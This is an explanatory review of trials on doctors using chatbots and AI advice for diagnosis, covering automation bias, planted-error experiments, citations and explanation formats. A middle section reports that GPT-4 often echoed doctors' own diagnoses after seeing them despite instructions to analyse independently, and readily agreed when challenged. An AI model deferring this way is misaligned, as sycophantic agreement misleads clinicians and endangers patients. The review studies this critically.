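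The largest effect among qualified doctors comes from a trial in Pakistan. *The impact of large language models on diagnostic reasoning among LLM-trained physicians* reports that Ihsan Ayyub Qazi and colleagues trained 60 doctors in AI, then randomly assigned them to work with or without an LLM. Among the 58 who finished, those with the LLM scored 71.4% and those without it scored 42.6%. According to LUMS, Qazi's university, the LLM was GPT-4o, and the training lasted 20 hours and covered how to recognize the AI's mistakes.

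Both groups took the course, so the 27.5-point adjusted difference measures the effect of having GPT-4o. Measuring what the training added would have required an untrained group with GPT-4o. The design therefore can't support the conclusion in the preprint's abstract that the trial shows a "critical need for AI education". The doctors without GPT-4o also scored far lower than the American ones, which left more room for improvement.

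Most other trials with GPT-4o and similar models also found a benefit. *Impact of LLM Assistance on Physician Decision-Making* found a significant improvement among 249 doctors in Indonesia, Kenya and the Netherlands. In *Large language models enhance diagnostic reasoning of medical students in rheumatology*, 77.5% of students' top diagnoses were right with an LLM and 32.4% without one. No student without an LLM correctly diagnosed one of the cases, a rare inflammation of the blood vessels. *AI CONSILIUM* (Bokov, Panin and colleagues, 2026) summarizes two meta-analyses from 2026 in which clinicians with an LLM did better on average on several measures of diagnosis. The size of the benefit varied widely, and journals may have been less likely to publish trials with disappointing results.

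### AI as a first or second opinion

Everett and colleagues gave 70 doctors the six vignettes from the first trial but changed how the doctors worked with the model. They gave GPT-4 standing instructions to analyse the case independently, compare its analysis with the doctor's and comment on each diagnosis. One group saw the AI's analysis before answering. The other group answered using ordinary references, pasted the case and their answers into the system, and could then revise their answers.

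Doctors who saw the AI first scored 85%. Those who answered on their own first scored 75%, then 82% after seeing the AI. The AI alone averaged 87% (the abstract gives 90%, apparently the median of 89.5% rounded up). Part of the rise from 75% to 82% could come from looking at a case twice. The 85% is stronger evidence that the AI helped, because it comes from a separate, randomly assigned group.

Overall scores did not differ significantly between doctors who saw the AI's analysis first and those who saw it later. Doctors who saw it first scored 8.9 percentage points higher on the final diagnosis and next steps, the four points that most affect a patient. In the other group, this part of the score rose in 52 cases after the doctors saw the analysis and fell in 12. The falls were usually only one point.

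### A voice copilot in simulated consultations

Participants in those trials did not have to question a patient. In *Real-Time Artificial Intelligence Diagnostic Copilot in Simulated Primary Care Consultations* (Cusacovich, Pinilla and Garcia Castro, 2026), by contrast, 13 family doctors in Madrid conducted 260 spoken consultations with virtual patients voiced by GPT-4o. In 140 of the consultations, a program built on GPT-4o and GPT-4o-mini listened to the conversation and displayed possible diagnoses, questions to ask and examinations to perform. It also searched more than 1,000 clinical guidelines.

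The doctors could submit up to three diagnoses. Their list included the correct one in 75% of consultations with the copilot and 65% without it, an adjusted difference of 12.3 percentage points (2.7 to 22.6). The first diagnosis was correct in 56% with the copilot and 51% without it, a difference that could be due to chance. Consultations took about 11% longer with the copilot.

The program also produced suggestions in the other 120 consultations but hid them from the doctors, so the researchers could compare how often doctors agreed with the suggestions with and without seeing them. The table shows how often a doctor's first diagnosis matched the program's main suggestion. Cusacovich and colleagues report the results for wrong suggestions. For right ones they give only the number of matches, so the totals here assume that the suggestion was right in every consultation where they did not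 class it as wrong.

| Program's suggestion | Doctor saw it | Doctor did not see it |
|---|---|---|
| Right | 73 of 89 (82%) | 47 of 73 (64%) |
| Wrong | 29 of 51 (57%) | 19 of 47 (40%) |

Seeing the program's suggestion made doctors about 18 points more likely to agree with it when it was right and 17 points more likely when it was wrong. On these figures, they resisted wrong suggestions no better than right ones, and their accuracy rose because the program was right more often than wrong. This looks like automation bias, but the evidence is weak because the increase for wrong suggestions was not statistically significant (P = .09), with an adjusted interval from −3 to 37 points.

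The raw figure of 57% would overstate the copilot's effect, because doctors made the same mistake as the program 40% of the time even when its suggestions were hidden. Some cases mislead both people and models. About 21 of the 29 matching errors with the copilot would be expected anyway, so the display may have caused roughly eight.

The gain in accuracy may be smaller in an ordinary clinic. The researchers picked difficult cases and barred doctors in both groups from using outside references, while a real GP could look up a guideline. The paper also lists Medsys AI, the company that makes the copilot, among its affiliations.

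Cusacovich and colleagues estimate that the copilot raised accuracy by 44 points in the hardest quarter of cases and lowered it by 8 in the easiest. They defined difficulty by how well the unassisted doctors did in the same study, which exaggerates the contrast. If every unassisted doctor happened to get a case right, the case counts as easy, and the copilot can only match that result or appear harmful.

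### Why doctors with a chatbot score below the chatbot

In four of these trials, researchers scored doctors and the AI on the same scale. The figures are averages, except those in the first row, which are medians.

| Trial | Doctors without AI | Doctors with AI | AI alone |
|---|---|---|---|
| Diagnosis (Goh and colleagues, 2024) | 74% | 76% | 92% |
| Management (Goh and colleagues, 2025) | 36% | 43% | 44% |
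| Diagnosis after AI training (Qazi and colleagues) | 43% | 71% | about 83% |
| First or second opinion (Everett and colleagues) | 75% | 85% / 82% | 87% |

In the second and fourth trials, the gap between the doctors with AI and the AI alone was small enough to be due to chance. In the other two, it was over ten points. Sánchez lists three explanations for the gap in the first trial: ineffective prompts, dismissal of correct suggestions, and anchoring (sticking to one's first idea). He adds that the trial tested none of them. Of these, Goh and colleagues discuss only prompts in their paper.

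The doctors in the first trial got no training in how to use GPT-4, while the researchers gave it the whole case with a refined prompt. Only a fraction of the doctors realized they could paste in the whole case and ask for a full answer, according to a New York Times story quoted by Goforth (2024) in *Diagnosis*. The rest tended to ask narrow questions, as they would with a search engine. Members of the public have the same difficulty. Science News' *Paging Dr. Google … Dr. GPT is in the house* describes an experiment in which volunteers got less accurate diagnoses from chatbots than researchers did by entering the full scenario.

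Everett and colleagues removed much of this problem by showing every doctor how to paste in the case and writing the model's instructions in advance. The gap fell to between two and five points. This fits the explanation well, although their doctors were also more used to AI (9% had never used a generative tool, compared with 16% in the first trial). The Pakistani doctors still scored 11.5 points below GPT-4o after 20 hours of training, so knowing how to use the model does not seem to close the gap completely.

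The same New York Times story reported that doctors in the first trial often weren't persuaded when the chatbot contradicted their diagnosis. The paper gives no count, but the copilot study allows a rough estimate of how often doctors pass over correct advice. In 16 of the 89 consultations in which the displayed suggestion was right, or about one in six, the doctor put something else first.

But doctors are sometimes right to resist a chatbot's advice. In Pakistan, doctors outscored GPT-4o in 31% of cases, and Qazi told LUMS that these involved warning signs and details of the patient's circumstances that the AI seemed to have missed. A doctor who always deferred to it would have scored lower in those cases. Some of the 31% is probably due to chance, since scores vary from one answer to the next.

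In the trial by Everett and colleagues, doctors who saw the AI's analysis before forming a diagnosis did better than those who answered first, at least on the final diagnosis and next steps. This would be expected if doctors anchor on their first diagnosis. But the doctors who answered first had also shown their answers to the AI, which changed its analysis in response. They may have received worse advice as a result, so the trial can't separate the effect of anchoring from the effect of the AI adapting to the doctors' answers.

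The rubric may also account for part of the gap. A doctor who reads GPT-4's answer, accepts its diagnosis and types two of the six findings it listed will score below GPT-4 while making the same decision for the patient. Nobody has measured how much of the 16 points came from this, but in the management trial, adjusting for the length of answers reduced GPT-4's benefit by more than two-fifths. Of these explanations, weak questions have the most support from the trials.

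### When the model defers to the doctor

Everett and colleagues had told the model to finish its own analysis before considering the doctor's answers, but they noticed in the transcripts that it often didn't. They then checked 58 encounters, half from each group, to see whether all three of the doctor's initial diagnoses appeared on the model's list. The doctors who saw the AI first had written nothing beforehand, so the researchers compared the model's lists in that group with answers from doctors in the other group.

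| | Model had not seen the doctor's answers | Model had seen them |
|---|---|---|
| All three diagnoses on the model's list | 3% | 48% |
| All the doctor's next steps on the model's list | 24% | 52% |

The 58 encounters covered only two vignettes, and the researchers planned the check after seeing the transcripts, so the exact percentages may not hold elsewhere. But the rise from one case in 29 to 14 in 29 is large enough to take seriously.

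This is hard to prevent, because the doctor's guess is still part of the text from which the model computes its answer, even when the model is told to disregard the guess. Training also encourages sycophancy, since people tend to give high ratings to answers that agree with them.

Doctors can mistake a model's repetition of their own diagnoses for confirmation. A match on all three diagnoses is rare when the model has not seen the doctor's list, so it is much stronger evidence than a match from a model that has, but the two look the same on the screen. In the survey after the trial, 96% to 97% of the doctors agreed that seeing the AI's recommendations had increased their confidence in their own list.

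This could easily happen with the woman with aching thighs. If the junior doctor types, "I think her muscles ache from a week in bed. Do you agree?", a chatbot can write a sensible paragraph about bed rest and muscle pain, and the doctor may stop looking for other causes. If he instead asks, "What could cause new muscle pain in this patient?" and pastes in her medicines, without offering a guess, the chatbot is more likely to mention simvastatin.

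A false detail in the question can do the same damage. If the doctor misreads the chart and writes that her blood test for muscle damage was normal, the chatbot can't check the record. It will probably treat the result as fact and move muscle damage down its list. The answer may then be well reasoned but wrong, and the doctor won't notice the error unless he rechecks his own question.

The model can also introduce false details. In one transcript, it wrote that a patient had a fever when the case gave a temperature of 99.6 °F (37.6 °C), below the usual American threshold of 100.4 °F. When the doctor objected, the model thanked the doctor and agreed. The doctor was right, but a model that tends to agree might also have accepted a wrong correction, so its agreement doesn't confirm that the doctor remembers the case correctly.

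Showing the AI's answer first keeps the AI from echoing the doctor's diagnoses, but gives the doctor less chance to form an independent judgement. A doctor could avoid both problems by writing down a list of diagnoses, keeping it out of the prompt, and comparing the two lists afterwards. Everett and colleagues did not test this, because their second-opinion group had to paste its answers into the system.

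### What vignettes leave out

In a vignette, another doctor has already questioned and examined the patient, chosen the relevant results and written them up in order, which is a large part of diagnosis. The format also suits an LLM, whose training text includes many cases written the same way. The virtual patients in Madrid did have to be questioned, but they could not look frightened, forget a medicine or have an abdomen that was hard to examine.

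Time pressure in the trials also differed from that in clinical practice. The doctors in the first trial had an hour without interruptions, and the researchers told them to put quality ahead of finishing. A doctor discharging patients late at night might paste in the whole case to save time, or might ask one hurried question and accept the answer. The trials can't show which is more common.

The doctors' answers had no consequences for patients either. A missed diagnosis only lowered a doctor's score by a few points. Higher scores may not make patients healthier. In a trial in Kenyan clinics, *Generative AI-enabled clinical decision support system in primary care*, LLM assistance did not significantly reduce treatment failures.

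The evidence also comes from a narrow set of cases and participants. Everett and colleagues used the same six vignettes as the first trial, so any peculiarity in those cases affects both results. Most participants in the two trials practised internal medicine at American teaching hospitals, and they had volunteered for a study of AI.

Finally, the AI was usually right. When it scores around 90% alone, a doctor who accepts all its answers will also score around 90%, which will count as success in the trial. To test whether doctors notice serious mistakes, researchers have to put mistakes into the advice, as *Automation Bias in Large Language Model Assisted Diagnostic Reasoning Among AI-Trained Physicians* did.

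## Trials in which the advice was deliberately wrong

A chatbot's natural mistakes are a poor way to find out who follows wrong advice, because a good chatbot makes few and tends to make them on the same cases. If 44 doctors each work through six vignettes with a model that gets one vignette wrong, only 44 of their 264 answers come after wrong advice, and all 44 are about the same patient. If doctors often miss that patient's disease anyway, nobody can tell whether they copied the model or made the mistake unaided. The Madrid copilot study had this problem because doctors put the program's wrong diagnosis first in 40% of consultations even when they couldn't see it.

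Researchers who plant errors can give correct advice to some doctors and wrong advice to others on the same case. They can also include enough wrong advice to measure its effect. These trials are somewhat less realistic, because the researchers decide how obvious each mistake is and usually include far more mistakes than a working system would make.

### Mammograms with false suggestions

The method is older than medical chatbots. In *Automation Bias in Mammography*, submitted in September 2022, two months before OpenAI released ChatGPT, Dratsch, Chen and colleagues had 27 radiologists read 50 mammograms with what they believed was a new AI system. For each mammogram, the program suggested a BI-RADS category, a standard grade that helps doctors decide what to do next. The first ten suggestions were correct, which gave the radiologists reason to trust the program. Of the next 40, 12 were wrong.

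The group sizes in the table come from *AI Bias May Impair Radiologist Accuracy on Mammogram* (2023), a press release from RSNA, the radiological society that published the study.

| Radiologists | Correct category when the suggestion was right | Correct category when the suggestion was wrong |
|---|---|---|
| Inexperienced (11) | 79.7% | 19.8% |
| Moderately experienced (11) | 81.3% | 24.8% |
| Very experienced (5) | 82.3% | 45.5% |

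The gap in accuracy between the least and most experienced radiologists was less than 3 percentage points when the software's suggestions were right, but 26 points when they were wrong. A hospital that assessed its radiologists only on cases the software got right would therefore see almost no difference between a beginner and someone with 15 years in the job. Even the very experienced group read only 45.5% of the wrongly labelled mammograms correctly, though this figure is rough because the group had only five people.

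The inexperienced radiologists were also the most likely to follow a suggestion that was too high, which in practice could send a healthy woman for more tests. All the groups read faster as the experiment went on, perhaps because they had become more practised or had begun to rely on the program.

Sánchez points out that an error rate of 12 in 40 is far above that of systems in clinical use, and that no patient depended on the readings. The experiment therefore exaggerates how many bad decisions such a system would cause per hundred mammograms. It may still understate the chance that a radiologist follows any one error, because a radiologist who has just seen several bad suggestions has more reason to be on guard than one who hasn't seen any for a month. AHRQ, the American federal agency for research on health-care quality, warns that clinicians may become less vigilant when an AI rarely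 errs, and then miss the few errors it makes.

### Planted errors in ChatGPT's advice

Qazi and colleagues ran a similar test with a chatbot between 20 June and 15 August 2025 and published it in NEJM AI in 2026 as *Automation Bias in Large Language Model Assisted Diagnostic Reasoning Among AI-Trained Physicians*. Forty-four doctors from several medical institutions in Pakistan took part, in person or by video call. All had completed 20 hours of training on what LLMs can do, how to write prompts and how to evaluate the output critically.

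The doctors had 75 minutes for six invented patient cases. They could use ordinary references, and each case came with an optional recommendation from GPT-4o. Half the doctors, chosen at random, got GPT-4o's recommendations unchanged. The other half got recommendations with deliberate errors in three cases. The cases came in random order to keep the doctors from noticing a pattern.

In *Trust or Verify?* (Lahore University of Management Sciences, 2025), three doctors marked the answers without knowing which group they came from. The team registered its scoring plan before the trial, and the plan matches the 19-point rubric of the American trials.

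*Automation Bias in Physician-LLM Diagnostic Reasoning*, Lahore University of Management Sciences' entry in another trial registry, describes the planted mistakes as "subtle yet clinically significant errors that should be identifiable by trained doctors". In an invented example, the recommendation for the woman with aching thighs might put a viral infection first and add that simvastatin is an unlikely cause because she has taken it for years without trouble. She has indeed taken it for years, but a doctor who sees that she started clarithromycin in hospital, and remembers that it interacts with simvastatin, has enough information to reject the conclusion.

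| | Sound advice in all six cases | Errors in three of six cases | Adjusted difference (95% interval) |
|---|---|---|---|
| Diagnostic reasoning score | 84.9% | 73.3% | 14.0 points (8.3 to 19.7) |
| Top diagnosis correct | 90.5% | 76.1% | 18.3 points (10.0 to 26.6) |

The researchers had planned to recruit 50 doctors, which they expected to be enough to detect a difference of 8 points. They recruited 44, but the difference they found was large enough that the shortfall did not matter much.

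The 14-point loss is an average over six cases, three of which had sound advice in both groups. If the wrong advice had no effect on those three, the whole loss came from the other three, where it averaged 14 × 6 ÷ 3 = 28 points per case. The same calculation gives an interval of roughly 17 to 39 points. The unadjusted scores give a loss of 23 points per case.

According to NEJM Clinician, about 70% of participants in both groups consulted ChatGPT. The wrong advice could not mislead doctors who never opened it, so those who did probably lost more than the overall average of 28 points. If the other 30% lost nothing, the average loss among those who opened it was 28 ÷ 0.7 = 40 points.

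The assumption about the sound cases may be wrong. A doctor who caught one planted error might have stopped trusting GPT-4o and ignored good advice on the next case, or spent too long checking the suspicious case and rushed the others. Either would mean that part of the 14-point loss came from the sound cases and that the loss per wrong case was below 28 points.

Scores also varied more among the doctors who received errors (standard deviation 30.5 points, compared with 19.7). That would happen if some doctors rejected the wrong advice and kept nearly all their points while others followed it and lost most of them. If the sound cases were unaffected, these doctors still named the right disease first in more than half of the cases with planted errors. Some had presumably recognized the error, and others had never looked at the advice.

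All the participants had been trained, so the trial can't show how much the training helped. Sánchez draws the same conclusion, noting that training did not prevent the effect in these doctors but that untrained doctors might have lost more points, fewer or the same number.

### Lost help and added harm

According to the registry entry, a bigger gap between the groups indicates stronger automation bias. But the doctors in the comparison group also had GPT-4o, which gave them sound advice on every case. The gap therefore includes both the points that good advice would have added and the points lost to over-reliance, which are those that doctors would have earned alone but lost by following bad advice.

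Because no group in the trial worked without AI, its results can't separate the harm done by wrong advice from the loss of the help that right advice would have given. Suppose a doctor scores 85% on a case with right advice and 57% with wrong advice, a difference of 28 points. If she would have scored 65% alone, 8 of those points are harm and 20 are lost help. If she would have scored 80% alone, 23 are harm and 5 are lost help.

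The same team's trial of LLM access, *The impact of large language models on diagnostic reasoning among LLM-trained physicians*, allows a rough estimate of the missing score for unaided doctors. In that trial, LLM-trained doctors in Pakistan gained 27.5 points from GPT-4o. If sound advice helped as much in the planted-error trial, unaided doctors would have scored about 57%. The doctors in that trial scored about the same on the cases with planted errors, so nearly all of their loss would come from not having sound advice rather than from being misled. The estimate is weak because it uses a gain measured in other doctors. The rubric could also hide some harm, since a recommendation with the wrong diagnosis can still list several correct findings, and a doctor who copies them earns points while treating the patient for the wrong disease.

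Studies that measured unaided performance have found harm. Sánchez describes an eye-tracking experiment in which ten readers from the NHS breast-screening service each assessed 60 examinations twice, once alone and once with an AI's prompts. For cancers that the AI had overlooked, the readers' median sensitivity was 39% with the AI, compared with 71% unaided. The missed cancers were errors of omission, because the software had flagged nothing. The experiment was small, and the researchers had deliberately included many cases in which the AI was wrong.

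*Cognitive reshaping and resurgence of humanness*, a paper on medical education, cites a simulated diagnostic study of 223 health professionals. Wrong AI recommendations lowered their accuracy significantly below its starting level. The paper reports that correct recommendations raised the probability of an accurate decision tenfold, but this must refer to the odds, because a probability that starts above 10% can't increase tenfold.

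In another experiment, by Jabbour and colleagues, clinicians' accuracy was more than four points above baseline when they saw a standard model's predictions with explanations, but a systematically biased model reduced it, according to AuntMinnieEurope's *AI imaging bias reduces diagnostic accuracy*. These results make it likely that some of the loss in Pakistan was added harm, but they can't show how much, because marks on an image are a very different kind of advice from a chatbot's written case analysis.

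### The same advice from a colleague

Zwaan, Rodman and Shimizu object to calling the result automation bias. They argue that wrong information makes doctors perform worse whoever supplies it, and that the same advice from a colleague would have had the same effect. On this view, the goal should be calibrated trust rather than less trust. That means a high RAIR as well as a high RSR, since a doctor who is frightened into rejecting everything a chatbot suggests will have a perfect RSR but a RAIR of zero.

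To learn whether wrong advice misleads doctors more when they think it came from an AI, researchers would have to give doctors the same wrong advice, tell half of them that it came from an AI and the other half that it came from a colleague, and compare the two groups' errors. With a third group that received no advice, they could also tell whether the wrong advice made doctors perform worse than they would have alone or merely failed to help them.

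In *Do as AI say*, Gaube, Suresh and colleagues (2021) compared advice labelled as coming from an AI system with advice labelled as coming from a human, but they had no group that got no advice. They recruited 138 radiologists and 127 doctors trained in internal or emergency medicine, who are less expert at reading chest X-rays. Each doctor diagnosed eight patients from an X-ray, a short history and written advice, which was right for six patients and wrong for two. Human experts wrote all the advice, but half the doctors were told that it came from an AI system and the other half that it came from an experienced radiologist.

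Radiologists did about 40% better with right advice than with wrong advice, and the other doctors about 38% better. The label made no significant difference to either group's accuracy. This supports the objection, at least for X-rays, but doesn't prove that the labels are equivalent, because the result for the less expert doctors (P = .08) is compatible with a modest effect.

The radiologists rated the advice as lower in quality when they thought it came from an AI, but they relied on it just as much. Surveys of whether doctors trust chatbots may therefore be poor predictors of how doctors will use a chatbot's answers.

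Individual doctors' results differed a great deal. Among the radiologists, 28% misdiagnosed both cases in which the advice was wrong, and another 28% diagnosed both correctly. Among the other doctors, 42% misdiagnosed both and 17% diagnosed both correctly. Gaube and colleagues call the doctors who misdiagnosed both "susceptible", but two cases are too few to classify anyone reliably, and some of these doctors would have missed the diagnosis without any advice. No characteristic the researchers measured, including experience, predicted which doctors would misdiagnose both cases.

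*Non-task expert physicians benefit from correct explainable AI advice when reviewing X-rays*, a follow-up, used the same materials with only correct advice. Doctors were more accurate when the advice was labeled as coming from AI, so the label can matter. The objection fails if the label also makes doctors more willing to accept wrong advice, but an experiment with only correct advice can't test that.

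A line of text signed by an unnamed radiologist is also a poor substitute for a colleague. A colleague may sound unsure, and the doctor can ask how she reached her conclusion. Gaube and colleagues note that automated recommendations usually express no uncertainty and allow no conversation. A chatbot does allow conversation, but Everett and colleagues found that a model readily adopted the doctor's own diagnoses, so questioning it is less informative than questioning a person.

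How often the junior doctor asks for advice also matters. He might ask a chatbot ten questions during a night shift but wake the consultant only once, so he could receive many more wrong answers from the chatbot, even if a wrong answer from either is equally persuasive.

Nobody appears to have repeated the comparison of labels using advice from a chatbot. The result would matter more for choosing a remedy than for deciding whether one is needed, since the mistake is just as bad for the patient either way. Reminding doctors that the advice comes from a machine might help if they defer to machines in particular, but if they defer to any confident advice, they need a way to tell which advice is wrong. The same Pakistani team has since tested a signal meant to help doctors do this, and it raised scores by 7.6 points in *Mitigating Automation Bias in Physician-LLM Diagnostic Reasoning Using Behavioral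 Nudges*.

### How often advice can be wrong and still help

Advice that is sometimes wrong can still be worth having. Suppose right advice raises a doctor's score by *g* points compared with working alone, wrong advice lowers it by *l* points, and a fraction *e* of the advice is wrong. The average change is then:

(1 − *e*) × *g* − *e* × *l*

This is positive when *g* is greater than *e* × (*g* + *l*), so advice helps on average only if:

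*e* < *g* ÷ (*g* + *l*)

Both *g* and *l* are measured from the doctor's unaided score, which the planted-error trial lacks. But their sum is the difference between the score with right advice and the score with wrong advice, estimated in the trial at 28 points per case. The break-even error rate is therefore *g* ÷ 28. Using 28 as *l* would count *g* twice.

The table uses four values of *g*: 2, 7, 14 and 27 points. Doctors gained about 2 points from GPT-4 in the American diagnosis trial and about 7 in the management trial. The value of 14 is invented, and 27 is close to the gain in Pakistan.

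| Gain from right advice (*g*) | Loss from wrong advice (*l* = 28 − *g*) | Break-even error rate |
|---|---|---|
| 2 points | 26 points | 7% |
| 7 points | 21 points | 25% |
| 14 points | 14 points | 50% |
| 27 points | 1 point | 96% |

A chatbot that is wrong one time in ten would lower average scores in the first row and raise them in the other three. The third row matches the error rate in the planted-error trial. If sound advice raised those doctors' scores by more than 14 points, even the group that received wrong advice half the time scored higher than it would have without AI.

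The true gains from right advice are probably a little higher than in these examples, because the model made some mistakes in the ordinary trials, which lowered the average. The values also come from different doctors and cases, so the table illustrates the trade-off but can't be used to certify any particular chatbot.

A rubric weights every point equally, even though some mistakes harm patients more than others. Suppose a point lost to wrong advice does three times as much harm as a point gained from right advice does good. With *g* at 7 and *l* at 21, the break-even rate drops from 25% to 7 ÷ (7 + 3 × 21) = 10%. A weight of three may be too low for questions such as whether two medicines can be taken together, where one wrong "yes" could put a patient in intensive care.

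The relevant error rate is the one for the questions doctors actually ask. A chatbot might be wrong on 3% of all medical questions but on 20% of those that leave a doctor stuck, and doctors who use it only when stuck will face the higher rate. The three quantities also affect one another. If a newer model errs half as often, doctors may check it less, so each remaining error would do more damage. With *l* at 21 points, cutting the error rate from 10% to 5% would halve the expected loss, from 2.1 points per case to about 1. If *l* rose to 30 because doctors checked less, the expected loss would fall only to 1.5 points, so the better model would help less than its error rate suggests.

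### Medical students before and after a chatbot

The average can also improve while some people do worse. Hayden, Blanco and colleagues (2026), in *Diagnostic reasoning with and without AI*, counted those who did worse in a class of 185 second-year medical students who had not yet begun clinical placements. After a lecture on what AI can and can't do, the students ranked the possible diagnoses for a case, consulted a chatbot built into the exercise, and ranked them again.

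Accuracy improved for 65 students, worsened for 26 and stayed the same for the other 94. The students who had done worst on their own improved the most.

Nobody re-ranked the diagnoses without a chatbot, so some of the changes in both directions may be second thoughts. The weakest students also had the most room to improve, and some of them had probably done badly by chance the first time. The whole class worked on a single case, so a different case could have produced a different balance of gains and losses.

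Hayden and colleagues conclude that the students did not reliably distinguish helpful from harmful influence, because students whose accuracy rose and students whose accuracy fell both rated the AI as more influential than did students whose accuracy stayed the same. But a student who rearranged her list because of a chatbot will naturally call it influential, even if she suspects the new order is worse. The researchers could have tested whether students can tell the difference by asking them, before revealing the answer, which of their two lists they thought was better.

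## Experiments on how advice is shown: citations, explanations, confidence and timing

A chatbot can give the same wrong diagnosis as a bare name, after a page of reasoning, or with links to three guidelines, and it can do so before or after the doctor has formed an opinion. Companies and hospitals can change all of this without changing the model, so researchers have tested which ways of presenting advice help doctors and pharmacists reject mistakes while still accepting good answers.

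### Citations that seem to support a wrong answer

Chanda, Wies and colleagues (2026), in *Large language models improve physician accuracy but lead to false reliance*, studied what doctors do with the sources behind an answer. Their team, led from the German Cancer Research Center, built CORA, a retrieval program that answers questions about skin disease. One LLM searches 72 European guidelines and a dermatology textbook, then checks whether the passages are sufficient. If they aren't, it rewrites the query and searches again, up to a total of three rounds. A second LLM answers from the ten best passages and lists the ones it used. In the experiment with doctors, the second LLM was Llama-4 Scout, which a hospital can run on its own computers.

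Forty-six doctors from 21 countries each answered 16 multiple-choice questions, for a total of 736 decisions. The doctor first answered each question alone. The screen then showed CORA's answer and the passages it cited, with the relevant sentences highlighted. The doctor had to mark whether each passage supported CORA's answer, regardless of whether that answer seemed correct, and could then keep or change the original choice.

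Accuracy rose from 70.8% to 82.6%. Of the 46 doctors, 37 improved, 8 stayed the same and 1 got worse.

| | Right after seeing CORA | Wrong after seeing CORA |
|---|---|---|
| Right alone (521 decisions) | 498 | 23 |
| Wrong alone (215 decisions) | 110 | 105 |

The doctors corrected nearly five errors for every right answer they overturned. In 171 decisions the doctor was wrong and CORA was right, and the doctor switched in 110 of them, so the rate of accepting needed corrections (RAIR) was 110 ÷ 171 = 0.64. In 48 decisions the doctor was right and CORA was wrong, and the doctor kept the right answer in 31 of them, so the rate of resisting wrong advice (RSR) was 31 ÷ 48 = 0.65. The doctors gave up the right answer in the other 17. They also overturned six right answers that CORA had agreed with, so wrong advice can't explain those six.

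By the same counts, CORA was right in 644 of 736 decisions (87.5%). A doctor who always followed it would have been more accurate than the group (82.6%), and one who could always tell its right answers from its wrong ones would have reached 94%.

The main finding concerns the passages. Chanda and colleagues split the disagreements by whether the doctor thought that at least one passage supported CORA's answer:

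| Did a passage seem to support CORA? | CORA right, doctor wrong: doctor switched | CORA wrong, doctor right: doctor kept own answer |
|---|---|---|
| Yes | 93 of 121 (77%) | 8 of 23 (35%) |
| No | 17 of 50 (34%) | 23 of 25 (92%) |

Doctors gave up their own right answer in 15 of 23 cases when a citation seemed to support a wrong one, and in 2 of 25 cases when there was no apparent support. They had to read and rate every passage before they could continue, so they hadn't skipped the check.

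A passage can cover the right disease and drug without containing the fact needed to answer the question. Suppose the junior doctor's chatbot attributes the woman's aching thighs to a viral infection and links to a paper on muscle pain in respiratory infections. The paper is real, and such infections do cause muscle pain. A doctor who opens the link will find the words he expects, but nothing about whether this woman's pain comes from a virus or from simvastatin.

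The 95% interval is 17% to 53% for the 35% figure and 79% to 100% for the 92% figure. The intervals are far apart, so chance is unlikely to explain the whole gap, but 48 decisions are too few to estimate its size precisely.

The larger problem is that the researchers observed apparent support rather than assigning it at random. The doctors rated the passages after seeing CORA's answer, and those already partly persuaded might have marked a passage as supportive for that reason. Some of the doctors' right answers were probably guesses, which they had little reason to defend. The wrong answers with supportive-looking passages may also have been more plausible, and might have misled doctors even without the passages. CORA always showed citations, so the experiment can't establish that an answer without them would have done less damage. To test this, Chanda and colleagues propose showing right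 and wrong answers with supporting evidence, evidence that only matches the topic, contradictory evidence or no citations.

Scepticism about unsupported answers also led doctors to reject correct advice. In the 75 disagreements where no passage seemed supportive and one side was right, CORA was right 50 times. The doctors kept 23 right answers of their own, but also 33 wrong ones. If they had ignored CORA whenever the passages looked unhelpful, they would have avoided two more changes from a right answer to a wrong one, but lost 17 corrections.

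The passages could still help doctors judge CORA's answers. Three doctors rated the citations for 192 questions. CORA was right on 93% of the questions where a majority of them found at least one supportive passage, and on 66% of the others. A lack of support is therefore a useful reason to check an answer again, but it isn't safe to stop checking just because a passage seems to support the answer.

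The highlighting and compulsory ratings made doctors read more carefully than they would on a busy ward. The researchers also hid the names of the guidelines and the textbook, and a familiar name could make a weak citation more persuasive. Chanda and colleagues cite an experiment in which citations raised people's stated trust in LLM answers even when the citations were random.

Retrieval added little accuracy to the strongest model tested. On exam-style questions for which the search had found sufficient material, GPT-5 scored 92.7% without retrieval and 93.0% with it. On case reports published after its training, it scored 77.1% without retrieval and 80.5% with it. Citations from a strong chatbot are therefore valuable mainly because they let the reader check the answer, the step that failed in 15 of those 23 cases.

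### One answer, a list, or the reasoning

Explanations could work better than citations, because a doctor can compare the reasoning with the patient. *The effect of medical explanations from large language models on diagnostic accuracy* (Spitzer, Hendriks and colleagues, 2026) tested 101 American radiologists on 20 cases from a *New England Journal of Medicine* picture quiz. Each case had a short history and at least one CT or MRI image, and the radiologists typed their diagnosis rather than choosing from options. One group worked without AI. The other three saw GPT-4's advice as a single diagnosis with little or no explanation, as a list of the five most likely diagnoses with a short reason for each, or as step-by-step reasoning towards one diagnosis.

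| Form of advice | GPT-4's main diagnosis right | Radiologists' gain over no AI, in points (95% interval) | Radiologists followed GPT-4 when it was wrong |
|---|---|---|---|
| Single diagnosis | 75% | 5.0 (−1.8 to 11.8) | 25–31% |
| List of five | 65% | 2.5 (−4.0 to 9.0) | 63–80% |
| Step-by-step reasoning | 80% | 12.2 (5.3 to 19.2) | 30% |

The ranges in the last column depend on whether the explanation was right or wrong. Step-by-step reasoning also beat the single diagnosis by 7.2 points and the list by 9.7.

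Part of that advantage came from better advice. The step-by-step version was right on 16 of the 20 cases, while the first diagnosis on the list was right on 13. After Spitzer and colleagues adjusted for whether GPT-4's diagnosis and explanation were right, participants' odds of a correct diagnosis were still 1.7 times as high with step-by-step reasoning as with a single diagnosis, and 2.8 times as high as with the list.

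Spitzer and colleagues also compared the groups only on cases where all three versions were equally right or equally wrong, which left eight cases, judging by the percentages. The radiologists scored 96% with the list, 94% with the reasoning, 90% with the single diagnosis and 78% without AI, and the reasoning had no significant advantage. This suggests that the format makes little difference when the advice is good, though Spitzer and colleagues point out that the comparison leaves out the cases in which advice could matter most.

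The rates of following wrong advice also come from different sets of cases, since the list was wrong on seven and the reasoning on four. Radiologists without AI might have made some of the same mistakes on those seven, as the Madrid doctors did when the copilot's suggestions were hidden. Still, the gap between 30% and at least 63% is large, and Spitzer and colleagues offer a plausible reason. In older psychological research, people who saw a list of possible causes tended to overlook the ones it left out, and a longer list seemed more complete. A doctor who asks a chatbot what could cause muscle pain usually gets such a list. If it gives five other causes but omits the simvastatin, the doctor may think it is complete.

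The radiologists found all three forms about equally helpful, so a hospital that chose a product based on its doctors' preferences would have missed the difference in accuracy.

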